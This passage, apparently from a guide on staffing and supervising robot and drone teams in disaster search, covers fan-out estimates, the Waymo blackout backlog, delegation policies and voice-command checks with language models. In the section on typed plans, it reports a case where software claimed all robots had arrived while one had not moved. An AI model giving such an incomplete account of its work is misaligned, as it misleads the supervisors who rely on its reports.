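The two times are hard to measure accurately. Timing a supervisor's use of the controls misses the looking and thinking that make up much of an interaction. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, therefore measure how many robots a person keeps going and how long each stays active, and calculate the interaction effort from those. Both times also depend on more than the machine. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, link the free time a supervisor has for other robots to the design of the interface as well as to the robot's autonomy. The surroundings matter too, since a drone can go longer without attention over open fields than among power lines. Somebody also has to decide what counts as acceptable work, because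 a lower standard lengthens the measured neglect time even when the drone is the same.

### Why seven is too many

With seven drones, the supervisor is busy every second. If one instruction takes 40 seconds instead of 20, each of the other six drones waits 20 seconds for its turn. A quick instruction later doesn't recover the lost time, because the next drone isn't due for its instruction yet.

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding the time that machines spend waiting. A drone waits in a queue while the supervisor helps another. It also waits until she notices that it has a problem, and again while she works out where it is and what it was doing. Suppose that these delays average 20, 10 and 10 seconds. The fan-out falls from seven to three:

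fan-out = 120 / (20 + 20 + 10 + 10) + 1 = 3

This is a cautious estimate, since the supervisor can spend part of one drone's wait helping another. The queueing time also depends on the number of drones, which the formula is supposed to find, so whoever sets up the team has to get that time from a rehearsal or a simulation.

Some experimental evidence suggests that switching between robots takes extra time. Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, had people look for disaster victims through the cameras of simulated robots. People who each had 12 robots of their own took an average of 103 seconds to mark a victim on the map after the victim appeared on camera. The average was 88 seconds when a beep after 30 seconds prompted them to move to another robot, and 129 seconds when the software forced them to move. Gao and colleagues suggest that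 the forced switch interrupted people's work and made them spend extra time regaining awareness.

Two more of the formula's assumptions fail in the flood. It assumes that the supervisor has only the machines to manage, but she is also trying to reach a searcher who has gone silent. It also assumes that the machines need help at unrelated times, but one rise in the river can stop several at once.

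### What operators managed in experiments

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports that one experienced operator can supervise up to 15 uncrewed aircraft but fully control no more than three. Both numbers come from four small studies with expert military operators in a simulated control room.

Porat and colleagues studied five operators who only monitored the condition of their aircraft. At first the operators used a paper checklist and a screen that showed one aircraft at a time. Monitoring five aircraft this way exhausted them within an hour. Checking one aircraft took about five minutes, and tracing a fault to its source took 13 minutes. The team then marked each reading as normal, near its limit or faulty, and showed all the aircraft on one screen. With this display, operators noticed most faults within about five seconds, whether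 they were monitoring five aircraft or ten. When the map showed each aircraft as a single icon, they could monitor 15 to 17.

Adding graphs of each reading over time helped operators trace most faults in under five minutes, but the work took up so much of their time that they could manage only ten aircraft instead of 15. Diagnosing most faults on ten aircraft may well be better supervision than managing 15 without doing so.

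Controlling the mission and the cameras was much harder. Ten operators each used three aircraft to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven quit before the four-minute scenarios ended, and the other three finished with some success. In a later test, operators did better with three aircraft, but they had software aids and only one place to watch. With four, they felt lost among the video feeds, and some ignored one feed altogether. Three is therefore an upper limit for an expert with good tools and a single task, so it is a poor number to use for planning.

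Porat and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments in which operators handled four or five vehicles when they were in the loop, meaning the vehicles waited for their approval, and eight to 12 when they were on the loop, meaning the vehicles acted unless the operator stepped in. The higher number doesn't show that operators oversaw more, since the vehicles may have taken actions that nobody had time to judge. In one of these experiments, by Ruff and colleagues, operators performed better when they approved each step than when they only had a veto.

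Adding a second kind of task can hurt a supervisor's performance more than adding several machines. In the last of Porat and colleagues' studies, operators patrolled a border fence with slow ground vehicles. When one person steered a vehicle and another watched the fence, they missed 2% of the hazards and took three seconds to spot one. One person doing both jobs for a single vehicle missed 5% and took nine seconds. One person who only watched, but for five vehicles, missed 3% and took 4.5 seconds. Only three people did the tests alone, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern supports keeping the flood team's drone coordinator off the radio.

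### Sharing machines among several supervisors

If the flood team has two drone coordinators, each could take three drones, or both could share all six. According to queueing theory, if the work is the same and both coordinators are equally fast, drones wait less on average in a single shared queue, because neither coordinator sits idle while the other has a backlog.

Gao and colleagues had 24 pairs of people, most of them strangers to each other, supervise 24 simulated robots per pair. In half of the pairs each person had 12 robots, and in the other half both shared all 24. The two arrangements did not differ significantly in victims found, victims missed or errors. People who shared robots reported a lower workload, and the difference was clearest for the more heavily loaded partner. They also talked for about three minutes in a 25-minute session, compared with less than one minute in the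 other pairs. Pairs that talked more made somewhat fewer errors, though the experiment can't show that talking was the reason.

To see when it helps for operators to back each other up, Gao and colleagues simulated the pairs on a computer and made one operator up to six times slower. With separate robots, the slow operator worked about three times as long as the partner. With shared robots, the slow operator worked only about 1.5 times as long, because the faster partner took over some of the work, and the number of missed victims rose more slowly. But when work arrived evenly, sharing brought little benefit, and if one operator slacked, the other had to do the extra work. Gao and colleagues conclude that backing up is worthwhile only when the load is uneven. The load will usually be uneven in a flood, because the water doesn't rise everywhere at once.

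Sharing aircraft among operators causes problems that a queueing model leaves out. In Porat and colleagues' studies, three operators sharing three aircraft missed 1% of the vehicles leaving a building, and a lone operator missed 3%. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the lone operator. The team also took 13 minutes to settle into the mission, and the lone operator took 3.5. The comparison is uneven because only the lone operator had the software aids. Porat and colleagues conclude that one person does better when the cameras cover overlapping areas, and a team does better when the views are unconnected. They aim for two aircraft per operator, with a third on demand.

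A sensible compromise for the flood is to give each coordinator one bank of the river and let either take over a drone when the other falls behind. Some of the pairs who shared robots in Gao and colleagues' experiment worked in much the same way, dividing the robots by number or location and changing the division as they went. Each person's screen showed which robots their partner was steering. The flood team needs a similar display, or each coordinator may assume that the other has dealt with a problem.

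The rule for deciding which machine gets help also affects how much a given number of people can achieve. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 robots that learned from human help and found that a better rule for allocating the helpers raised the return on their effort by up to 8.8 times.

### The ratios in use today

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That comes to about 43 cars per assistant. US regulators have approved operations in which one pilot oversees four drones. In July 2026, the aircraft maker Wisk and NASA completed a simulation in which one supervisor on the ground oversaw three autonomous aircraft (Ryan, *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, 2026).

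It would be a mistake to conclude that Waymo's staff are ten times as capable as drone pilots, because the jobs differ.

| Arrangement | Machines per person | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo remote assistance | About 43 | Answers a car's question, then waits for a question from any other car; doesn't watch the cars |
| US drone approvals | 4 | Oversees all the flights at once |
| Wisk and NASA simulation | 3 | Supervises every flight and talks to air traffic controllers |
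| Watching aircraft for faults (Porat and colleagues) | Up to 15 | Looks for abnormal readings; has no mission to run |
| Controlling missions and cameras (Porat and colleagues) | Up to 3 | Directs each aircraft and interprets its video |

Waymo's assistants work most like call-centre staff. They typically spend seconds answering a car's request for advice, and the car may reject the answer. The Wisk supervisor, by contrast, has to know where all three aircraft are even when none of them needs anything. Wisk and NASA measured response times, delays, awareness and workload, but Ryan's report gives no results, so the trial is not yet evidence that one supervisor can safely handle three aircraft.

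Under the fan-out formula, one assistant could serve 43 Waymo cars only if each car went at least 21 minutes between requests, assuming an interaction takes 30 seconds. Outsiders can't check whether the cars do. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies that the senator questioned in 2026 refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo wrote in its reply, published with those of Aurora (2026) and five other companies, that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before anyone answers. That makes a high ratio of cars to assistants more plausible on an ordinary day.

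### When every machine asks at once

An average ratio also doesn't show how bunched the requests are. Suppose 300 cars ask for help at the same moment, each request takes 30 seconds, and 70 assistants are on duty. The requests add up to 9,000 seconds of work, or 129 seconds per assistant, so the queue takes a little over two minutes to clear. Spread evenly over an hour, the same requests would occupy the assistants for less than 4% of their time, so the hourly average would make the operation look overstaffed.

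A queue that clears in two minutes may be tolerable, but a queue keeps growing if requests keep arriving faster than people can answer them. Seventy assistants can handle 140 such requests a minute. If 200 a minute arrive, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait more than four minutes. A stationary car may also block others, which then send requests of their own.

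### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a concentrated spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog.

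Waymo (2026) reported to the state's public utilities regulator that some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests rose well above their usual volume and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited at dark intersections until an answer came. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo at first kept the number of stops confidential, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, and released it three weeks later. Some cars must have stopped more than once, so SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, appears to count stops as cars when it writes of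 over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. According to Waymo, congestion and other drivers also caused some of the stops.

SFCTA reports that Waymo cars still delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency-responder hotline 31 times and were kept on hold for 53 minutes on one call, according to testimony in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the city that the same surge had slowed the hotline.

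A high ratio of cars to assistants is unlikely to explain when the backlog formed. Waymo had started calling cars back to its depots at about 3 p.m. because the power had failed at its own buildings, and the backlog formed two hours later, when more cars requested help at once. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, as Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, noted in a piece for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. He points out that staff may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

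Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo's account largely supports his view. The company had introduced the confirmation requests early on, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. A cautious rule that delays one car by a few seconds can overwhelm the staff when hundreds of cars follow it at once.

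Waymo was also late to suspend the service. Its representatives told a city hearing that they had wanted passengers to finish their journeys, and that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars there request help less often. These are good remedies because they deal with the surge before it reaches the staff. It is harder to say whether Waymo also has enough staff, since it declined to tell the city its ratio of remote assistants to cars or when it would expand its capacity.

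### A staffing procedure

The steps below use the flood team and the invented times given earlier.

1. *Measure the ordinary load.* Time each kind of machine in a rehearsal, with everybody's other duties running, and include the delays in noticing a problem and regaining awareness. On the corrected fan-out of three, six drones need two coordinators. The ground robots and trucks take up 85% of a third person's time before any waiting, which is too much. Running two ground robots at a time instead of three brings this down to 60%.

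2. *Give the people on the ground their own contact.* Fan-out leaves them out altogether. If 12 searchers each check in every 15 minutes and a call takes 45 seconds, the calls fill 60% of one person's time on a day when nothing goes wrong. Searchers also get cold, ask for relief and need advice that nobody can give in 20 seconds, and one silent searcher can take up a person's whole attention. The deputy who keeps the check-in list should therefore look after no machines. The searchers also need a line that stays open when the machines are all calling, unlike the hotline in San Francisco.

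3. *Plan for the worst few minutes.* Choose an event that would make many machines ask at once, such as a sudden rise in the river. If all 11 machines need 40 seconds each, three people need about two and a half minutes to answer them, and one person needs more than seven. Compare that wait with how long each machine can safely stay where it is. A truck on high ground can wait, but a ground robot in a flooding cellar can't. The event should be one that could really happen, even if it is rare. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after the power failure regulators should demand proof that robotaxi companies could cope with an earthquake.

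4. *Decide beforehand when to shrink the operation.* If the wait is too long, the team can cut the number of questions, call in reserves or run fewer machines. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer cars available, bring in more staff or move work to another centre. The flood team could set a limit of three unanswered requests, after which a named coordinator brings two drones home without asking the supervisor. A limit agreed in the morning spares everyone a debate at the worst moment.

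5. *Check for too little work as well.* Two of Porat and colleagues' operators sharing two aircraft found the mission calm to the point of boredom, and the Tempe crash showed how a person's attention can drift when automation rarely needs help. Someone with little to do should take on a real task, such as comparing new photographs with the map, or give up the post and join the reserve. Breaks matter too, but companies don't agree on them. May Mobility gives its remote staff ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks.

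6. *Overlap the shifts.* Waymo's examples of its shifts run from 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., which leaves an hour of overlap at each change. The incoming flood supervisor should use that hour to take over one part of the team at a time, and repeat back every open problem: who is silent, which approvals are pending and which settings have changed. The Australian controllers who marked a conflict for later and then forgot it show what can happen to a problem that everybody has seen. Both supervisors should know the exact minute at which authority passes, and should postpone it if requests are piling up.

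7. *Count again after every change.* New software may reduce the number of requests, and a larger fleet or a new safety rule may increase it. If the team can't find enough people for its worst few minutes, it should send out fewer machines.

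## Giving the team a plan and changing it under way

Even with enough people in the command vehicle, nobody can steer 11 machines move by move, so the flood supervisor needs orders that each cover several agents and many minutes of work. She can set a goal for the planning software, call a play that the team has rehearsed, or write a policy in advance on what the machines may do alone.

### One order in three forms

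Suppose she wants the team to look for a searcher who has missed his check-in at the school.

Stated as a *goal*, the order is "Search the school and the streets within 200 metres of it by 14:40, ahead of everything else." The planning software chooses the drones, their routes and which other sectors to leave uncovered.

A *play* is a named plan that the team has agreed in advance, with a few details left open. Miller and Parasuraman borrowed the idea from team sports for their Playbook system, which they describe in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). The supervisor calls a play and fixes as many of its details as she likes, and the software fills in the rest. In the flood she might say, "Missing searcher, at the school, two drones." In this play, one drone flies to the searcher's last reported position and the other follows his planned route. The nearest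 pair of searchers walks towards him, and the trucks stay out of those streets.

As a *policy*, she writes the order in the morning: "If a searcher is five minutes late checking in, send the nearest drone to his last reported position and tell the deputy. Don't take that drone away to fill a gap in coverage. Ask before moving a truck."

The times in the table are rough guesses for this invented team.

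| Form | Time to give the order | What she can predict | What she leaves to the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 seconds, plus a look at the proposed plan | Where the search will happen, but not which drones will go or what they will leave undone | Choice of drones, routes, timing and which other work to drop |
| Play | 5 seconds, after a rehearsal | Who does what, and in which order | Which drones are nearest, and their exact routes |
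| Policy | None at the time, but several minutes in the morning | What will happen, but not when | Noticing that he is late, and choosing the drone |

Miller and Parasuraman argue that, for automation of a given competence, taking work off a person makes the automation's behaviour harder for that person to predict. Setting a goal has this effect. Plays and policies avoid some of the unpredictability because the work is done in advance, at a quieter time, but they cover only situations that somebody anticipated. If a footbridge has collapsed since the rehearsal, two searchers following the play will head towards a river they can't cross, and the supervisor has to change that detail or set a goal instead.

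She will need all three, but the policy would have helped most at 14:20. The searcher was due to call at 14:10, so at 14:15 the policy would have sent drone 5 to his last position and kept it there when the planning software would otherwise have moved it.

### What a person adds to an automated planner

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues tested how much a person can improve on software that already plans for itself. Each participant supervised two unarmed aircraft, an armed aircraft and a boat, all simulated. The vehicles had to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones.

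The planner was decentralised, so the vehicles divided the tasks among themselves. Each vehicle bid for a task according to how much the task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder took it. The vehicles could therefore carry on if they lost contact with the ground. Operators worked with goals. They marked areas to search, set priorities, identified targets, approved weapon launches and decided whether to accept each new plan. They could also test whether the vehicles had room for an extra task before committing them to it.

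Each participant did three ten-minute sessions, in which the software offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The researchers measured the area searched, the targets found, how well the vehicles tracked them, the hostile targets destroyed and how busy the operator was. For comparison, one operator did 27 sessions, accepting every plan immediately and never adding a search area.

People who worked with the planner found up to 50% more targets than the obedient operator and searched up to 30% more of the area. They changed about 30% of the plans it proposed. But they did not measurably improve tracking, which required quickly calculating where several targets would be and when a vehicle should go back to look. They did not destroy more hostile targets either, since the software already had the armed aircraft in position when permission came.

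The design of the planner explains much of the gain. It planned each vehicle's search only four waypoints ahead to keep its calculations fast, so it could neglect distant areas that a person would easily see on the map. People were also better at judging when to return to an area. Human input might help less if the planner planned further ahead.

The comparison behind the 50% figure also uses only the nine of 31 participants who reviewed the plans when prompted, as instructed. Those nine had performed significantly better than the other 22, some of whom largely ignored the software. Cummings and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators who refused to work with the planner made the whole system perform worse and increased their own workload.

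For the flood team, the result supports letting the supervisor choose where to look and when to look again, while the software calculates routes and timing. It gives no reason to have her check the routes. She should keep some decisions regardless of the scores. The operators had to approve weapon launches because a mistake would be grave, and the same reasoning applies to sending a truck down a lane where people are walking.

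The experiment also tested how often to prompt people to consider a new plan. The software could produce one about every ten seconds, but people searched significantly less of the area when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every 120. With the obedient operator, too, the area searched grew as the interval lengthened, probably because vehicles had more uninterrupted time to search. The flood software should therefore not offer plans that are only slightly better than the current one. Cummings and colleagues designed their software to offer a new plan only if it was expected to perform at least 10% better, though the experiment used fixed intervals instead.

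### One supervisor and a team of robots underground

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, teams of robots searched tunnels, caves and underground buildings for objects such as backpacks, phones and heated mannequins. Only one person per team, the "Human Supervisor", could communicate with the robots once they entered the course. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) explains that the rule was meant to push teams towards more autonomy. The winning team's supervisor used several computers in the early rounds and a single one in the final.

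*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes the missions in which robots with an operator did better than robots alone. In the controlled part, two expert operators each ran half-hour missions with three or four ground robots on an outdoor course in Brisbane. They spent 70% of the mission time in "directed autonomy", in which the robots bid for tasks among themselves and the operator influenced them by adding a task or marking an area as a priority. No operator drove robots by hand for more than about three minutes of a mission.

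With an operator directing them, the robots found 90 of 96 objects, compared with 81 without one, and covered about 11% more ground. On one course, a new obstacle left a narrow gap that kept the autonomous robots out of a whole section, but an operator got the robots through. In easier conditions the two arrangements scored about the same, and on one course the autonomous robots found all 16 objects four minutes sooner.

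Some of the difference may come from correcting finds rather than directing robots, because in the autonomous missions an operator still confirmed each find but was not allowed to correct its label or position. There were also only two operators, both with about 100 hours' experience, so the results are weak evidence of what a newcomer would add.

Operators took an average of 103 seconds to look at a possible find when they were also directing the robots, compared with 68 seconds when they weren't. They also rated the work as more demanding when they directed the robots. In a real search, a picture waiting in the queue might show a survivor, so the flood team should have somebody other than the drone coordinator look at the pictures.

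### Copilot and the time to deploy a robot

Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gave its supervisor an aid called Copilot, which mainly helped with starting the robots. Each robot needed a long series of steps in the right order, such as switching on the hardware, launching the software and checking the sensors. In an earlier round, a crew member had directed the supervisor from a paper checklist.

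*Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes Copilot, which generated a mission's tasks from a template for the robots the supervisor picked. Four robots needed about 60 tasks, each with a duration, a time window and a list of tasks that had to come before it. Copilot scheduled them and revised the schedule every second or two. It checked the conditions before each task and the result afterwards, retried tasks that failed and alerted the supervisor if the retries failed too. The supervisor still made a go or no-go decision before a robot entered the course.

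Much like a play, the template fixes the steps in advance and leaves the choice of robots open. But according to *NeBula* (2021), Copilot also treats the supervisor as a member of the team and schedules tasks for every member, including her. This is helpful for a checklist, though a flood supervisor would need to be able to put her own tasks aside when somebody goes missing.

Agha, Otsu and colleagues (2025), in *An Addendum to NeBula*, report that CoSTAR sent in six robots in under one minute per robot. That figure applies to one run of the final event, when all six entered within 5 minutes and 31 seconds. In the other two runs, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, only the first three robots took no more than a minute each. The average in the earlier round, without Copilot, was more than five and a half minutes per robot.

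Even the slower runs were a large improvement, but Copilot may not account for all of it, because the team had also rebuilt the interface and the event was different. Deployment time also doesn't measure how well one person directed the robots once they were inside. Designers of such aids can learn from the first version of Copilot. The supervisor had to start and confirm most tasks by hand, which meant less to remember but more to click. The method did not scale well to more robots, so the team automated more of the steps.

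### Policies about deciding, reporting and obeying

A policy has to set how much freedom a machine has in each kind of decision. Petersen and von Stryk offer four settings in *Towards a General Communication Concept for Human Supervision of Autonomous Robot Teams*. A robot may decide alone, act unless the supervisor vetoes its choice, propose an option and wait for confirmation, or list the options without recommending any. In their rescue example, a robot that detects a possible victim sends pictures and a map, and the supervisor confirms the victim, dismisses it or asks for more information. When it is uncertain whether a robot can cross rough ground, the robot reports what it intends to do and allows time for a veto.

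In the flood, a drone could change height on its own and could still move between sectors unless the supervisor vetoed it, but it would wait for confirmation before leaving a searcher who had gone silent.

Petersen and von Stryk would also let policies change with the supervisor's workload. When unanswered questions pile up, the robots would stop sending her decisions that go ahead unless she vetoes them, because the time for a veto would probably run out before she noticed them. This cuts down messages, but the robots would presumably act without anyone having had a chance to object. The flood team should allow it only for decisions that can't hurt anyone. Petersen and von Stryk had not yet run user studies, so their scheme is a good checklist for writing policies, but it isn't evidence that supervisors do better with them.

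The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) wrote policies for the whole team, including its people. Its software can permit an action, forbid it, require it or waive the requirement. The rules for coordination were ones that a good human colleague follows without thinking:

- Acknowledge an order, unless the person who gave it can see you carrying it out.
- Take orders only from someone above you in the chain of command.
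- Report when you have finished, again unless it is obvious.
- Tell the team leader when your condition changes.
- When the mission ends or is called off, return to base and let your teammates know.

IHMC demonstrated the rules on a military pier in Pensacola, where two people and five robots hunted for an intruder. A commander out of sight of the pier formed two teams by voice, one of only robots and one led by a lieutenant on foot. The commander then added a policy, also by voice, asking each team to report when it was in position. Later the lieutenant tried to use a robot that belonged to neither team. The software blocked the order with a message that he lacked the authority, so he asked the commander, who added the robot to the lieutenant's team with one spoken sentence.

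The flood team needs the same refusal when the deputy and the drone coordinator both want drone 5. The drone should obey only one of them at a time, and both should know which one. The exception is the safety officer's order to stop, which the drone must always obey. The pier demonstration had no comparison group, so it shows that such rules can work in the field, but not how much they help.

A supervisor can't use a policy to delegate authority they don't have. In Voshell, Tittle and Roth's *Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management* (2016), leaders of mixed teams delegate only within the authority they have been given. The paper uses the term "double-bind" for a situation in which a person has the responsibility but the automation has the authority. A policy that lets a truck choose its own lane creates a double-bind unless the supervisor can change the policy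 or stop the truck.

### Assigning tasks to people

The searchers on foot need different treatment, because they can see things the planner can't and may have good reasons to say no. Ramchurn and colleagues studied this with an outdoor game, AtomicOrchid, in *Human-agent collaboration for disaster response* (2016). Players with smartphones took the roles of medics, firefighters, soldiers and transporters, and rescued imaginary casualties while an imaginary radioactive cloud spread across the site. Each task needed players with particular roles.

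In some trials, human coordinators at a headquarters assigned all the tasks. In others, planning software proposed a task and a partner to each player, who could accept or refuse on the phone. If a player refused, the software made a new plan. With the software, teams completed more tasks and did so more efficiently, and the coordinators moved into a more supervisory role.

Players refused proposals that would have split up people already working together or paired them with someone far away. One refusal was usually enough to get a plan that kept the team together. The software had treated players with the same role as interchangeable, but the players preferred a partner next to them to a slightly better one across the site. Letting people refuse brought this local knowledge into the plan without anyone having to describe it beforehand. Ramchurn and colleagues warn that so much flexibility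 could lead to poor performance if nobody limits it. The players were also in no danger, so the trials can't show how often tired searchers in cold water would refuse a task, or how often they would accept one they ought to refuse.

When a searcher refuses a task, the flood team could ask for a short reason. If the reason is "The lane is under water", the plan should change for everyone, including the trucks. If it is "I'm with an injured resident", that searcher should be left alone until he says he is free. If it is "I'm exhausted", the message should go to the deputy. If two searchers refuse the same task, the supervisor should look at it before the software offers it to a third.

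Changes of plan are also harder on people than on machines. A drone that turns round loses a minute of battery, while a searcher may have to wade back the way he came, and after the third reversal he may stop taking the plan seriously. The software should therefore leave a searcher's task alone once he has accepted it, unless there is new danger or somebody's life depends on the change. Someone he knows should tell him about any change and the reason for it, and he should repeat the change back. Knowing the reason also helps him work out what the supervisor would want if the radio fails.

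### Spoken orders and language models

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, let people give a robot team orders in ordinary speech. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), ten drone operators searched simulated disaster sites with three drones. The operators gave orders by speech or by drawing on a map, and the system turned each order into a plan. It showed the operator a summary, with the reasoning and program code available, and the drones moved only after the operator approved. If an operator rejected a plan, the objection became a constraint on the next one.

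Across 400 trials of four methods, missions succeeded 94% of the time with this system and 87% with manual commands, and missions with the system took about 64% less time. When a language model controlled the drones directly, only 11% succeeded. Most of the benefit therefore came from the parts of the system around the model. Ji and colleagues write that approval completely removes the risk of the model's errors during execution, but the operator can stop only the errors they notice.

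A system can also mishear the order. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, tested thousands of synthetic spoken commands in 11 accents, with and without background noise. They made the test harder by leaving the drone unspecified in some commands. The software got both the command and the drone right 50.6% of the time with clean audio and 42.5% with noise. Telling the model to allow for words that sound alike, such as "two" and "too", raised this to 70.5% and 62.9%.

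That is still far too low to act on without checking. Even with the correction, the system wrongly carried out critical commands such as landing at a rate of 7.4% with clean audio and 15.3% with noise. It also confused "abort", which sends a drone home or makes it land, with "suspend", which makes it hover. The system sensibly rejects commands that a drone can't carry out in its current state, asks again when its confidence is low, and requires confirmation of critical commands even when its confidence is high. But the study had no human users, so it can't show whether people would catch the errors when asked to confirm.

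It makes sense to require confirmation before a drone aborts its mission, because an unwanted abort can end a search. But requiring it for a stop would waste seconds in an emergency, so the flood drones should hover as soon as anybody says "stop" and ask afterwards what the person meant.

Software that gets the words right can still produce the wrong plan. Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, had language models write plans in a fixed format for a fleet of 20 simulated robots. Between 70.0% and 87.3% of the plans from models running on a local computer passed the automatic checks, and the best model running on a remote server reached 95%. Enforcing the format helped some models but lowered one local model's pass rate from 87.3% to 19.1%. More powerful models might well do better, but a rescue team with an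 unreliable connection may have to use a model that runs on a laptop.

A plan could pass the checks and still be wrong, since some of them tested only its form and a few of its details. In simulation, three plans sent an extra robot to collect a load that another robot was already fetching. Once, an operator asked for robots in a column, but the model lined them up side by side. The plan passed as valid, and the robots had already formed the line when the route planner failed to find a way through for them. In another run, the software reported that all the robots had arrived while one was still at its starting point. An earlier change of plan had dropped that robot from the list, so the report covered only the robots still listed, not all those in the order.

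All 18 runs in Tuzov and colleagues' main series succeeded, but two of these replaced runs that had failed before a software change. The paper does not give an overall rate of completed missions.

Other systems run more checks before anything moves. *Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that checks each command in four stages, for its form, its meaning, whether the robot can physically do it and whether it is safe, and doesn't execute a command that fails any of them. People remain useful for correcting errors about the world. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes an operator who corrected a misidentification that would otherwise have prevented the rescue of critically injured people.

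If the flood supervisor gives orders by voice, the team should set up these checks:

1. The software repeats the order in one sentence, naming the agents, the place and the deadline, before it plans anything.
2. Ordinary software, not the language model, checks that every agent exists, is free and may take orders from the speaker, and that no two agents have the same job by mistake.
3. A route planner tests the movements against the current map, including the areas where people are on foot.
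4. The supervisor sees what will change, especially which searchers will lose their camera, and approves anything that could hurt someone.
5. Whenever the plan changes, the software compares the new version with her original words and lists any agent or place that has dropped out.
6. The final report accounts for every agent she named, including those that never set off.

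## Monitoring the plan and choosing which events deserve an alert

Software that can read a plan can also check events against it. If truck 2 is due at the school by 14:30, a program with the plan and the truck's position can detect that it is late, so the supervisor doesn't have to watch the clock. But in a flood almost everything deviates from the plan a little, so the software also has to choose which deviations to report to the supervisor.

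Wilkins and colleagues describe such an aid, which they call an execution assistant. Its main version helped army commanders follow an operation. A network supplied it with the positions of friendly units and sensor detections of the enemy.

### From the plan to an alert

Suppose that the flood team used the assistant, and that the plan told truck 2 to bring a boat to the school by 14:30. The assistant would work through six steps:

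1. *Read the task.* A movement task lists who moves, by which route, to where, and when the task should start and end. Each time has a type, such as "exactly at" or "no later than", so an early arrival need not count as a fault.
2. *Set up the checks.* Each kind of task has its own methods for checking place and time, which the assistant activates when the task begins. Wilkins and colleagues listed 62 kinds of army task, mostly from field manuals, and programmed 37 of them.
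3. *Filter the reports.* A component called the Watchman discards reports about agents that have no part in the supervisor's plan, and reports that show no significant change. A parked truck that keeps sending the same position causes no further work.
4. *Compare the rest with the plan.* Each remaining report triggers a check for danger to other team members and a comparison with the place where the plan expects the agent to be. Timers watch the deadlines, so the assistant can also react when an expected arrival doesn't happen.
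5. *Decide whether to interrupt.* The assistant estimates how useful an alert would be, taking into account the alerts it has issued recently.
6. *Show the alert.* The assistant gives the alert a priority and displays it. The supervisor decides what to do, because this version did not suggest remedies.

Step 4 is difficult when the agent is a group. Averaging the members' positions, the obvious way to locate a squad, can give a point where nobody is. For four searchers, two on each bank of a river, that point is in the middle of the river. In an example from Wilkins and colleagues, a squad of ten has to reach a place called Golf at 07:00. If the squad is following a road round a wide curve, nobody may be near the average position. One person who has stopped moving can also distort it.

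By default, the assistant treats a unit as out of position when it is more than 150 metres from where it should be. If nine people have reached Golf and the tenth is two kilometres back, their average position is 200 metres away and the whole squad counts as out of position. If the tenth is only one kilometre back, the average is 100 metres away, and the assistant raises no alert although somebody is missing.

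The right measure depends on the task. One person at Golf is enough to observe a valley, while an attack may need all ten. The assistant therefore used the average for ordinary movements, but when two units had to meet, it checked whether any of their members had reached the meeting point. A flood team could use an average to see roughly which streets a group has covered, but it should check each searcher's safety individually.

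### Eight kinds of alert

Wilkins and colleagues sort alerts into eight categories. The examples here are from the flood.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
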